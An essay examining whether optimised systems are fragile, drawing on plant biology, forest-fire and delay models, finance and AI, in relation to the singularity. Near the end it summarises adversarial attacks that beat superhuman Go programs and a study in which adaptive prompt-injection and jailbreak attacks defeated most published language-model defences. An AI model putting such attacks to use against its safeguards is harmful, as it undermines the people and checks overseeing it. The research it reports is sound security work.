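Olivier Hamant, a plant biologist at France's national research institute for agriculture, food and environment, distinguishes performance from robustness. In *The Optimization Trap*, an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification about his work, performance means reaching a goal (efficacy) while using few resources (efficiency). A delivery firm performs well if it has only the vans it needs on an average day. Adding two spare vans would lower its performance on most days but make it more robust, because it could still deliver when a van broke down.

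In *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation*, Hamant (2024) claims that plants are robust because they are not efficient. Several of their features might look inefficient to an engineer. Many processes in their cells are partly random. Plants carry families of similar genes, and a tree grows many leaves that do the same job. Some biological rhythms depend on delays that cells actively maintain, and cells use energy to maintain a voltage across their outer membranes.

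Hamant's least familiar example is inconsistency, which he calls incoherence. In an incoherent feedforward loop, a signal activates a gene and also activates something that represses the same gene. The two effects oppose each other. If the signal suddenly doubles, both get stronger, so the gene's output changes less than it would with activation alone. Such loops are common in the networks that control cells, and Hamant thinks they may shield a plant from outside disturbances.

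He blames the belief in optimised plants partly on Darwin's choice of starting point. Darwin introduced natural selection by comparing it with the breeding of crops and livestock, where people pursue a goal such as yield. Natural selection has no goal, but this is only weak evidence against optimised plants, because a process can get close to an optimum without a goal, as water does when it collects at the lowest point of a basin.

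Hamant argues against the idea that plants are optimised by noting that photosynthesis captures less than 2 per cent of the available solar energy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because growth is often limited by water or nitrogen, and capturing more light would then help a plant little. The study from which Hamant takes the figure, by Arp and colleagues, modelled an antenna that keeps noise down, and the model reproduced the colours of light that plants absorb. Plants may therefore be good at getting a steady supply of energy rather than a large one, which is a different objective and not obviously a failure to optimise. The same difficulty applies to the example of lions in the podcast's notes, which say they rest for 16 to 20 hours a day. That rest could be slack or an efficient way to live on few kills.

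Hamant goes further and writes that high robustness is incompatible with high efficiency. Research on how cells break down sugar supports a milder version of this claim. The process, glycolysis, makes ATP, the molecule that powers the cell, but it has to use some ATP before it can make more. A shortage of ATP therefore weakens the process that would replenish it, and the system is prone to oscillate. *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* (2024) reviews work by Chandra and colleagues on this trade-off between efficiency and robustness. They argue that evolution has produced feedback that manages the trade-off well by letting the cell adapt to changes in supply and demand, though this requires more complex enzymes. So the trade-off is real, but a system can also gain robustness by becoming more complex instead of less efficient.

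The same review reports Khammash's comparison of electronic amplifiers with gene circuits. In both, the main source of robustness is negative feedback, in which a system measures its own error and corrects it. A thermostat, for example, keeps a house at a steady temperature without a second boiler. The usual list of slack, variety and redundancy omits negative feedback, which engineers who optimise systems use all the time.

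Robustness also depends on the kind of disturbance. *Systems approaches and algorithms for discovery of combinatorial therapies* (2009) describes a conjecture by the biologist Hiroaki Kitano that, when resources are limited, a system that becomes more robust to some disturbances becomes more fragile to others. If he is right, a system that has lasted is robust to the shocks it has met, but its survival is poor evidence of how it would cope with new ones. This is as much a reason for caution about old, imperfect systems as about new, optimised ones.

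### From plants to societies and AI

Hamant thinks that people who want to imitate nature should imitate its robustness, not its supposed efficiency. He and the computer scientist Stéphane Grumbach apply this idea to technology and society in *How humans may co-exist with Earth?* (Grumbach and Hamant, 2020), which makes what its subtitle calls "the case for suboptimal systems". Grumbach and the archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw later summed up one part of that case in *The evolution of knowledge processing and the sustainability conundrum* (Grumbach and van der Leeuw, 2021), writing that the search for more optimisation may reach limits and may benefit individual entities at the expense of the whole system. The second of these problems is suboptimisation, not suboptimality, because it arises when nobody optimises for the whole.

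Grumbach and van der Leeuw also suggest that optimisation might remove things that matter, because people perceive and measure a limited number of the world's dimensions but their actions affect all of them. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, a few months after it opened, because moderate winds made it flutter in a way its engineers had not expected. A society that improves only what it measures may similarly disregard something it depends on. But the example also supports a reply to this argument, since engineers added flutter to their textbooks and went on optimising bridges with it included in their calculations.

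An earlier article, *Is incoherence required for sustainability?* (Hamant, 2023), examines feedback in societies. Systems analysts have identified a small set of recurring patterns, one of which is escalation, where two positive feedback loops fuel each other, as in an arms race. Hamant finds that none of the known patterns is sustainable, because they all amplify without end, and he proposes incoherence as a buffer. An intelligence explosion would also be a positive feedback loop, so the same worry applies to it. But ordinary negative feedback can also stop a process from running away, and a society could build that in, for example by limiting how fast a laboratory may scale up its models, without being incoherent or inefficient about anything else.

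The podcast extends the idea to economies and institutions. Diversity, redundancy and cooperation protect living systems, but Hamant says modern societies have replaced these protections with abundant resources, made possible by cheap energy. This is awkward for the argument against the singularity, because a large stock of resources is a form of slack. If Altman were right that energy will become plentiful, societies might have more slack than ever before. Hamant could answer that abundance hides the loss of the other protections until the resources run out. The Great Simplification lists four determinants of robustness: redundancy, heterogeneity, a link to the living and a deep link to the local territory. Researchers can measure biological counterparts of the first two, but the others read more like an ideal of how people should live.

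None of these authors makes the whole argument against the singularity. The podcast's notes list several worries about present-day AI, including that it serves performance and extraction, that people unlearn skills by relying on it, and that it makes them think alike. Grumbach and van der Leeuw do use the word "singularity", citing Chalmers, but they mean a change they believe is already under way, in which digital platforms displace older institutions and people play an increasingly subordinate role to machines. *Digital Revolution or Anthropocenic Feedback?*, an earlier article by Grumbach and Hamant, observes that living things turn to "horizontal" strategies for resilience, such as sexual instead of asexual reproduction, when resources become scarce. It suggests that digital platforms, which connect people directly and flatten hierarchies, may have spread for a similar reason. On that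 view, digital technology could instead be a source of robustness.

Others apply their ideas to the singularity directly, sometimes under the name "anti-singularity". They suppose that no intelligence is fully general and that fields like biology, which study the products of billions of years of tinkering, will only ever advance by trial and error. People would then manage many narrow AIs, each suited to its own surroundings, and diversity and adaptability would matter more than getting things right the first time. The obvious objection is that an AI able to do research in general could create and manage the narrow ones without people. The anti-singularity argument also differs from the five-step one because it predicts that there will be no single path of optimisation for a shock to disrupt.

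### Near-optimal systems with variable parts

Living things perform some tasks about as well as physics allows. People can detect single photons on a dark night, and bacteria follow chemical trails with a precision limited only by the random arrival of molecules at their surface. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) uses such cases to challenge the common argument that the parts of living things vary too much for evolution to have optimised them. For example, two healthy animals may differ widely in the number of channels in their nerve cells or the strength of the connections between them.

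Bauer and colleagues answer with some geometry. Think of performance as the height of a hill and of the settings of a system's parts as a position on the map. Close to the summit, the loss in height is

loss = ½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

where each d is the distance from the best setting in one direction and each λ measures how steeply performance falls in that direction. A "direction" is usually a combination of several settings. Suppose that λ is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of 0.1 in the steep direction costs 0.5, and it takes a step of 10 in the shallow direction to cost as much. If the summit is a long ridge, individuals can be spread out along it, all of them near the top.

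The researchers then calculated the λs for several systems, including a model of a three-cell circuit that controls feeding movements in crabs. The model has 20 settings for the numbers of different channels in the cells, and its largest λ was about ten billion times its smallest. Because loss depends on the square of the distance, some combinations of settings can vary 100,000 times as much as others and have the same effect on the circuit's rhythm.

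The human eye is a more intuitive example. An insect's eye arranges its lenses in a lattice almost as regular as a crystal, whereas the light-sensitive cells in a human retina are scattered much more randomly. Bauer and colleagues compared 1,141 receptors on a regular lattice with the same number placed at random and calculated how much visual information each arrangement captured per cell. At every level of noise they tried, the lattice captured only slightly more than any random arrangement. Evolution produced a more regular arrangement in the insect's eye, where disorder would do more harm because the spacing also sets the size of each lens, and a lens of the wrong size blurs the image.

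This removes one of Hamant's reasons for thinking that plants are not optimised. He points out that plant organs reach the same shape even though the arrangement of their cells varies. But Bauer and colleagues argue that a nearly optimal system should vary in this way, and that such variation is not "a retreat from optimality" to solutions that are merely good enough. Their results also show that a system can both perform well and be robust in one sense, since a system on a broad summit still works when its parts drift.

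The results don't show that optimised systems survive shocks. Each calculation measures how much the parts can vary while the task stays fixed, but a drought or a war changes the task. A system that tolerates drift in its parts may also not tolerate losing one. In the fly embryo, another system Bauer and colleagues studied, some combinations of settings hardly matter, yet removing a gene can still reduce performance even if everything else readjusts. They found the same broad summits in an artificial neural network with about 270,000 settings that had learned to classify all its training images correctly. The network could still fail on new kinds of images, a well-known weakness of such systems.

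### Survival of the flattest

A 2001 experiment did put fast and robust systems into competition. Claus Wilke, Charles Ofria, Richard Lenski and colleagues used digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and evolve. They raised two populations from each of 40 ancestral programs, under identical conditions except that one population in each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as its counterpart.

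The team then made the programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough. According to Caltech, a fast replicator on a high, narrow peak can lose to a slower one on a low, broad peak when mutations are frequent. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest".

Suppose a fast program makes 3 copies of itself in each generation, and 80 per cent of mutations ruin the copy they occur in. A slow program makes 2 copies, and only 20 per cent of mutations ruin one. If a quarter of all copies mutate, the fast program leaves 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 working copies and the slow one 2 × 0.95 = 1.9. If three-quarters mutate, the fast program leaves 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and the slow one 2 × 0.85 = 1.7. The slow program overtakes the fast one once more than half of all copies mutate.

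The experiment gives Hamant's view its clearest support, because programs that were worse on the obvious measure, speed, won by being robust. But it supports him only in part, because the fast programs won when mutations were rare, so robustness was not always an advantage. Selection had also fitted the slow programs to heavy mutation over many generations, so they were not carelessly made. They could withstand the disturbance they had evolved with, but nobody tested them against a shock that was new to them, which is what the argument about the singularity is mostly concerned with.

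### A gamble on good and bad years

Biologists call it bet-hedging when an organism's strategy accepts a lower average return in exchange for a steadier one. For example, two kinds of plant might grow in a place where years of good and bad weather are equally likely. The specialist thrives in good years and nearly disappears in bad ones, while the generalist does moderately well in both.

| | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 1,000 plants after ten good and ten bad years |
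|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | × 3 | × 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 6 |
| Generalist | × 1.6 | × 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.2 | about 38,000 |

The specialist has the higher average, so in any single year it is the better bet for someone who wants as many plants as possible, but it still dies out. Growth multiplies from year to year, so one good year and one bad year, in either order, multiply the specialist's numbers by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The equivalent growth per year is the geometric mean, here the square root of 0.6. The arithmetic mean is misleading because a few very lucky runs of years dominate it. Averaged over every possible run of twenty years, the specialist's numbers grow about 12,000-fold, but more than a quarter of that figure comes from the one run in which all twenty years are good, which has about a one in a million chance of happening.

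An advocate of optimisation will deny that the example shows an optimised plant losing to an imperfect one. The generalist is suboptimal for the size of next year's crop, but of the two it is the optimal choice for long-run growth. Someone who knew the odds could calculate the ideal mix of seeds, which is about 7 per cent specialists and 93 per cent generalists every year. A plant with that mix would grow very slightly faster than a pure generalist. The best choice also depends on the climate, since the pure specialist would overtake the pure generalist if more than about 71 per cent of years were good. So it makes little sense to ask whether optimal systems are fragile without specifying what they are optimal for and in which environment.

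This reply seriously weakens the claim that lasting systems are imperfect. Hamant accepts that natural selection acts on fitness, and he describes evolution as the product of stress tests. A plant that has passed those tests by holding something in reserve is imperfect only if judged by yield. The premise then amounts to the claim that systems last when they suit the conditions they meet, which is nearly true by definition and is no objection to optimisation. The builders of a singularity could optimise for long-run survival.

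The reply assumes that somebody knows the odds. Suppose that about once a century a third kind of year kills every growing plant, and that nobody has kept records for long enough to have seen one. The specialist, the generalist and the calculated mixture would all die out. Now suppose that some generalists leave a tenth of their seeds dormant in the soil each year. In ordinary years their growth falls slightly, from a factor of about 1.2 a year to 1.18 if all the dormant seeds survive. In the lethal year they lose nine-tenths of their numbers, but the dormant seeds survive. Anyone who optimised the plant using the available records would breed the dormancy out, because it reduces growth in every recorded year.

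The best version of the case for imperfect systems seems to be that people optimise against the shocks they know about, while old systems may contain protection against shocks nobody remembers. This can be true even if optimisation isn't bad in principle. The argument fits a singularity rather well, because people would have the shortest useful records of past shocks in a period when everything changes faster than they can follow. But the dormant seeds help only because they happen to be the right protection, and if the century's disaster were a soil fungus, they would be the first to die.

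### Which imperfections protect

Anyone who studies only the systems that lasted will tend to overrate whatever those systems have in common. Suppose an island once had 900 wasteful species and 100 efficient ones, and a quarter of the wasteful species and half of the efficient ones survived to the present. The survivors would be 225 wasteful species and 50 efficient ones. A biologist visiting today would find that 82 per cent of the surviving species were wasteful and might conclude that waste helps, although it had halved a species' chance of survival. This error is a form of survivorship bias, and the only way to correct it is to count the systems that failed as well. The Great Simplification cites sharks as robust generalists, but a list of old and successful generalists can't show how many other generalists died out. Wilke and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence than a long list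 of survivors because they could observe the losers of every contest as well as the winners.

Most imperfections probably don't protect a system. A third plant that multiplied by 1.4 in good years and 0.6 in bad ones would do worse than the generalist every year, and it would die out. Its poor results would give it no reserve to draw on later. Even real slack may be in the wrong place, as when a delivery firm has spare vans but all its drivers are ill.

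An imperfection can also be the result of robustness instead of its cause. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, illustrates this with the history of computer storage. Early hard drives had to be reliable, and therefore expensive, because a failed drive meant lost data. Engineers later spread partly duplicated data over an array of drives managed by a small computer. When one drive failed, they could replace it, and the controller would rebuild the missing data from the others while the system kept running. Since a single failure no longer mattered much, designers chose cheaper drives that failed more often. The most dependable storage systems are therefore full of unreliable disks, but their dependability comes from the duplicated data and the controller.

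Frank expects the same in living things. If a body gained a new protection against cancer, faults in its older protections would do less harm. Natural selection would then do less to maintain the older ones, and they might decay over time, leaving the body dependent on the new one. Frank calls this the paradox of robustness. He finds the logic compelling, but his best example is the hard drives. He admits that convincing biological examples are hard to find, since a researcher would have to trace when a protection appeared and what decayed afterwards. Still, because this may happen, finding sloppy parts in a long-lasting system is weaker evidence that such parts help systems last.

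Different kinds of redundancy also have different effects. Whitacre (2009), in *Degeneracy*, distinguishes plain redundancy, in which several parts are identical, from degeneracy, in which parts share some functions but differ in others. (This technical term doesn't imply decline.) Cells, for example, can process glucose through two pathways that do different things overall but can substitute for each other when necessary. Similarly, a hospital with two wards might have one spare nurse in each. If the nurses can work only in their own ward, an emergency that needs two extra nurses in one ward leaves it short. If both can work in either ward, the hospital can cope without employing more people.

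In a simple model of genes and proteins, Whitacre and a colleague found that systems built from identical spares could withstand mutations but had few ways to develop anything new. Systems built from overlapping parts could both withstand mutations and change. He concludes that only the second kind of robustness allows a system to keep adapting. This is a hypothesis supported mainly by one model, in what he describes as an opinion paper. If he is right, human planners tend to remove the overlaps that make systems adaptable. They usually give each component a single job so that people can see what causes what, which ties every reserve to its own task. Both kinds of system in the model had the same total amount of protein function, so the more adaptable ones owed their advantage to how that capacity was arranged. This is hard to reconcile with Hamant's claim that a highly robust system can't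 also be highly efficient.

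## Why optimised systems can be fragile

A planner with limited protection usually puts it where trouble is most likely. This keeps ordinary losses small but can make the loss from an unusual shock very large. Optimisation can therefore make a system fragile without reducing its total protection. The five-step argument against the singularity assumes that optimisation removes slack, variety and redundancy, but sometimes it only moves them.

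### A forest designed around its fires

Carlson and Doyle study this effect in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each square is either empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one square. If that square holds a tree, the tree burns and the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour, but it cannot cross empty squares. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land.

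If someone plants the trees at random, planting more raises the yield only up to a point. Once trees fill more than about 59 per cent of a large grid, separate clusters join into one that stretches from side to side, and a single spark can destroy much of the forest. Planting more trees at random then lowers the yield, eventually almost to zero.

Carlson and Doyle also used a computer to design the forest. In their example, most sparks fall near one corner. The computer starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always on the square that leaves the expected yield highest. Lines of empty squares form firebreaks between compact patches of trees. The patches are tiny where sparks are common and large where sparks are rare, because firebreaks take up space that could hold trees and are worthwhile only where fires are likely. The yield rises above 0.9, far higher than any random forest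 achieves. Carlson and Doyle call this state highly optimised tolerance.

A forest optimised for one pattern of lightning can lose more than an evenly divided one when the pattern changes. Suppose a forester has a strip of 100 hectares and can afford four firebreaks. Lightning nearly always strikes the eastern end, so she makes two patches of 5 hectares there, followed by patches of 10, 30 and 50. If these patches receive 45, 45, 6, 3 and 1 per cent of the strikes, the average fire burns 6.5 hectares. With four evenly spaced firebreaks, every fire would burn 20. If the climate then changes and lightning becomes equally likely to strike anywhere, the largest patch receives 50 per cent of the strikes instead of 1 per cent. The average fire now burns 35.5 hectares, compared with 20 in the evenly divided forest.

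Carlson and Doyle find the same weakness in their model. When they scatter sparks evenly over a forest designed for concentrated sparks, large fires become more common than small ones. The designed forest is also very sensitive to mistakes, because one stray tree in a firebreak lets a fire through to the next patch, while in a random forest an extra tree makes almost no difference.

But an optimised system can be fragile compared with how well it usually performs and still be safer than one nobody designed, so the random forest is not a good argument for imperfection. A strip with no firebreaks would lose all 100 hectares wherever lightning struck. Its losses would be the same whatever the weather, but they would still be greater than those of the forester's design under the weather she failed to foresee.

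Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in computer networks, which cope well with the loss of a router but badly with a software bug. They don't claim that their model describes any real system, even real forests. Its best-known prediction is that the sizes of disasters follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle report that one version of the model agrees well with data on wildfires and power cuts. But this is weak evidence that optimisation causes such disasters. In *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, Marković and Gros (2013) review several other mechanisms that produce similar distributions, some of which involve no optimisation.

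### Dividing a fixed amount of protection

The trade-off is easiest to see when the total protection never changes. Suppose three regions share one unit of it. A disaster strikes one region, and the loss is 1 divided by that region's protection. If p is a region's probability of being hit and r is its share of the protection, the expected loss is

p₁/r₁ + p₂/r₂ + p₃/r₃

Under a general formula that Marković and Gros derive, the best split gives each region a share of the protection proportional to the square root of its probability of being hit. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their square roots are about 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1, so the regions get about 70, 22 and 7 per cent of the protection. The expected loss is 1.82, compared with 3 for an even split. If the probabilities are actually reversed, the region with the least protection is hit nine times out of ten, and the expected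 loss rises to about 12.6, while the expected loss for the even split is still 3.

Defenders of optimisation have a good reply, which comes from a branch of mathematics called robust optimisation. Instead of choosing the option that does best under one forecast, a planner lists a set of possible conditions and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. If the planner knows the three probabilities but not which region has which, the even split is the optimal choice. To see why, take any split and average its expected loss over all six ways of assigning the probabilities to the regions. Each region then has a one in three chance of being hit, so the average is

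(1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃) / 3

When the shares add up to 1, the average loss can't be lower than 3. The worst case is at least as bad as the average, so no split can guarantee a loss below 3, and the even split guarantees exactly 3. The even split is therefore optimal for the more cautious goal of minimising the worst-case loss, although an observer might take it for a failure to optimise.

The even split protects fully against the worst case, but it costs 65 per cent more than the tuned one for as long as the forecast holds. A planner can get much of that protection for less with a hedged split. The one below is the best choice for someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the probabilities will reverse.

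| Split | Shares of protection (%) | Expected loss if the forecast holds | Expected loss if it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 70, 22, 7 | 1.82 | 12.6 |
| Hedged | 63, 21, 16 | 1.92 | 6.1 |
| Even | 33, 33, 33 | 3 | 3 |

By accepting a loss about 5 per cent higher in ordinary times, the planner halves the loss from a reversal.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, similarly point out that maximising the forest's average yield is dangerous even if the sparks never change, because it allows occasional enormous fires. A gambler who maximises his average winnings at favourable odds likewise stakes everything on every bet and eventually loses it all. Newman and colleagues therefore give large fires extra weight when choosing a design. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the ordinary optimum has an average yield of 0.904, compared with 0.900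 for a moderately cautious design and 0.888 for a very cautious one. Both cautious designs eliminate fires that burn the whole forest. The researchers also expect cautious designs to work better when the sparks change or firebreaks are faulty, because the largest patches are smaller, but they didn't test this conjecture.

These results seriously weaken the claim that optimisation as such makes systems fragile. Much of the fragility comes from trusting a single forecast or considering only the average outcome, and a planner can change both with a modest loss of performance.

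Robust optimisation can only protect against the possibilities on its list, though. If the disaster strikes a fourth region that nobody thought of, all three splits leave that region with no protection, and the loss has no limit. A reserve that can move after the disaster would help, as it did for the hospital whose nurses could work on either ward. But a planner can't calculate how large the reserve should be without some idea of what might happen, so the size must rest partly on judgement.

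### What feedback can and can't remove

Negative feedback, such as a thermostat's, needs no stockpile, but it has its own limits, one of which is delay. In a shower with a slow tap, the bather can correct the temperature if the water cools gradually. If the temperature fluctuates quickly, each correction arrives after the water has already changed, and trying to keep the temperature steady makes it swing more.

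Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a precise version of this limit in 1945. Let ω be the frequency of a disturbance, so that a slow drift has a low ω and a rapid flicker a high one. The sensitivity |S(jω)| is the size of the disturbance's effect with feedback, divided by its size without. A value of 0.5 means that feedback halves the effect, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. Bode's sensitivity integral is

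∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas must cancel. If feedback halves disturbances over a band of frequencies 10 units wide, it must amplify them elsewhere, for example by doubling them over another band of 10 units or raising them by about 7 per cent over a band of 100. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another.

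The equation holds only if the system is linear, meaning that a disturbance twice as large has twice the effect, and its workings do not change over time. The system must also be stable both with and without the feedback. At high frequencies, the response around the loop must die away at least as fast as 1/ω², as it does in most physical equipment because nothing reacts instantly. If the system would run away without feedback, the right-hand side is no longer zero. For a single runaway process, it is π times the process's growth rate without feedback, so faster growth forces the engineer to accept more amplification.

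No society meets these conditions. People change the rules as they go, and some of their protections don't rely on feedback, such as preparing for a forecast storm or insulating a house. Even in a system that meets every condition, the total harm need not stay constant, because an engineer can put the amplification at frequencies where hardly any disturbances occur. Bode's integral therefore doesn't prove that a society which protects itself against one danger must become more exposed to another, but it does give a good reason to check. A central bank that reacts strongly to every monthly figure might reduce slow inflation but add to short-term swings, and nobody would notice the swings if they measured only the inflation.

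An intelligence explosion would be a runaway process, and Bode's result suggests that the faster it grew, the harder it would be to control with strong feedback, such as constant monitoring and correction. But the result is for linear systems, and an intelligence explosion would be highly nonlinear, so the result can't be used to calculate how hard control would be.

### Timetables without spare time

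Transport and manufacturing provide more direct evidence about what happens when people remove slack. Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, model a schedule in which every task has to wait for several earlier ones. A train, for instance, may need a driver from one arriving train and passengers from another. The delay of each task is

delay = max(0, D − B) + new delay

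where D is the longest delay among the earlier tasks and B is the buffer, the spare time in the schedule. The new delay is random and stands for problems such as a jammed door.

If K is the number of earlier tasks that each task depends on, and short new delays are much more common than long ones, there is a critical buffer, B_c, which satisfies

B_c e^(1 − B_c) = 1/K

measured in multiples of the average new delay. (The equation usually has two solutions, and the larger is the critical buffer.) When B is above B_c, delays stay within bounds however long the system runs. When it is below, the average delay grows by B_c − B at every step, without limit.

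Suppose each train depends on two others, and new delays average five minutes. The critical buffer, or spare time between connections, is then 13.4 minutes. With a buffer of 14 minutes, the railway recovers from its delays. With 12 minutes, the average delay grows by about 1.4 minutes at every connection, so after twenty connections trains run almost half an hour later. A manager who had cut the buffer from 20 minutes to 14 would have seen little harm and might reasonably have expected little more from cutting another two minutes.

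In this simplified model, every task has the same buffer and nobody can reroute a train or find another supplier, so real systems should cope better. But they do sometimes collapse in this way. Moran, Pijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems*, recount how winter weather caused scattered delays on the Dutch railways early on 3 February 2012. The delays got worse throughout the day until controllers lost track of the situation and a significant part of the network shut down. Fleurquin, Ramasco and Eguiluz (2013), in *Systemic delay propagation in the US airport network*, built a model that reproduces how delays spread between American flights, and found an appreciable risk of system-wide disruption even under normal conditions. Shared crews and connecting passengers contributed most to the spread. A rail model in *Systemic collapse emergence from climate-induced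 perturbations in transportation networks* (2026) also has a threshold. The network absorbs the delays from light rain, but heavy enough rain makes them grow until every line jams.

Moran, Pijpers and colleagues argue that operators run so close to a threshold because of competition and forgetfulness. Spare crews and stocks of parts cost money every day, whereas the disaster they prevent may be decades away. After a long quiet period, the precautions look unnecessary and managers remove them. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which operators cut their buffers until a major breakdown occurs, regulators step in, and the cutting begins again. Banks do this with capital, the money they hold to absorb losses. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) adds that cost-cutting by individual firms can push a whole network to the threshold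 without any of them intending it.

This is suboptimisation, because each firm gets the savings from its own smaller stocks while the risk of a collapse falls on everyone. Somebody who optimised the whole railway and counted the cost of a shutdown would keep the buffers above the critical level. The evidence therefore supports a narrower premise than the five-step argument's: people remove protection when they don't bear the consequences of removing it, or when they have forgotten what it was for.

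The political scientist Brian Klaas draws a stronger conclusion in *Against Optimization*, that there is a direct trade-off between optimisation and resilience. He contrasts the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal for six days in 2021, disrupting supply chains around the world, with the loss of an undersea power cable between Estonia and Finland in December 2024. A ship probably severed the cable, and Estonia had no blackouts. However, engineers optimise power grids too, usually requiring that the power stays on if any one major component fails. Estonia's grid better supports the view that people can optimise a system and still keep a reserve in it.

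### Flat summits and cliffs

These thresholds are compatible with the finding by Bauer and colleagues that nearly optimal living systems tolerate a lot of variation in their parts. Those systems sat near smooth peaks, where a small error barely reduces performance. But an optimum often lies against a limit. The cheapest railway that still runs on time, for example, has a buffer only just above the critical level, so making the buffer slightly too small can make the whole timetable collapse.

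In finance, optimising a measure of risk can itself make a portfolio fragile. Value at risk is a common measure of how much a bank might lose. At the 1 per cent level, it is the loss that the bank expects to exceed only 1 per cent of the time. A bank can minimise this number by arranging for its worst losses to fall within that last 1 per cent, where they don't affect the measure. If the true chance of those losses is 1.1 per cent, the value at risk is enormous instead of small. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) proves that, in the settings it considers, optimising value at risk always produces a jump of this kind exactly at the threshold, which makes the result extremely vulnerable to errors in the bank's model. The same portfolio usually has no such jump before it is optimised.

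The degree of optimisation matters less than whether performance declines gradually or collapses just beyond the best point. Designers can sometimes find out by testing what happens when their assumptions are slightly wrong, and if performance collapses, they can choose a design a little short of the optimum. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly do this, accepting less than the peak yield.

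### Brilliant programs with strange weaknesses

AI systems can also be much better than people at a task and still fail at it in ways that people wouldn't. The standard example comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. Its most successful trick was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

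The forest model may explain this weakness. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it became strongest in positions that arise between good players. Good players rarely build such rings, so KataGo developed little defence against them, just as the forest in the model has few firebreaks where sparks are rare.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences against the trap: training KataGo on examples of it, training an attacker and a defender against each other over repeated rounds, and building a program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences worked against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three defended programs in most games. Go has fixed rules and only one goal, so systems for messier tasks may be even harder to defend.

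The same pattern appears in language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against attempts to make models ignore their safeguards or obey instructions hidden in the text they read. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The designers had protected their systems against attacks they had already seen, which usually leaves gaps that an opponent can find by trying new ones.

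None of this proves that greater skill causes the weakness. Beginners at Go fall into traps constantly, and a forest without firebreaks can burn in any weather. These studies also involve an intelligent opponent who searches for the flaw, which is not the case with a drought or a burst pipe. But they do show that high performance on ordinary cases, even far above the human level, is poor evidence of how a system will perform on unusual ones.

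A weakness in one system matters more when everybody uses it. Suppose five hospitals each rely on an AI system that fails on one day in a hundred. If the systems are different and fail independently, all five fail together on one day in ten billion, but if they are copies with the same flaw, this happens on one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a hospital that looks only at its own record has no reason to choose a different supplier.

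Buying AI models from different companies may protect against shared failures less than people expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, independent guesses would match only a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they had different makers and designs. This is some of the best evidence that progress in AI can reduce variety. But test questions are only a rough guide to failures in hospitals or power stations, and the study doesn't show that variety is impossible to preserve.

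### Whether AI would restore the buffers

Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum (2014) connect fragility to the singularity most directly. In *A World of Views*, they argue that the world becomes more fragile as it approaches a singularity, because technology amplifies mistakes along with everything else. Closer connections spread local disturbances around the world. People's reactions to events feed back into the events, as when traders sell because others are selling. Change also comes faster than institutions can understand it. They write that in large systems designed for efficiency, "tight interdependence means fragility", because the failure of one component can bring down the rest.

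Part of this claim can be tested with the delay model. If a task depends on one other, the critical buffer equals the average new delay. With ten dependencies it is 4.9 times as large, and with a hundred it is 7.6 times as large. Interdependence therefore requires more slack, but going from ten dependencies to a hundred raises the requirement by only a little over half. A highly connected world could stay stable if it kept adding buffers at this fairly slow rate. Veitas and Weinbaum are right about a world that adds connections while trimming its reserves, but interdependence needn't cause fragility by itself.

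Veitas and Weinbaum also exaggerate the contrast between machines and living things. They note that a person loses thousands of brain cells a day without noticing, while a single faulty bit on a chip can stop a large computer. Engineers have long known how to prevent this, as the arrays of unreliable hard drives show. Veitas and Weinbaum propose imitating evolution, which tries many things at once and keeps what works. This makes life as a whole "antifragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's word for something that benefits from shocks. But most species that have ever lived are extinct. Evolution can continue despite failed experiments because it runs so many, whereas humanity has only one civilisation. Veitas and Weinbaum don't oppose the singularity, since the best of the three futures they describe is one of abundance and expanding intelligence. The other two are collapse and forcible control.

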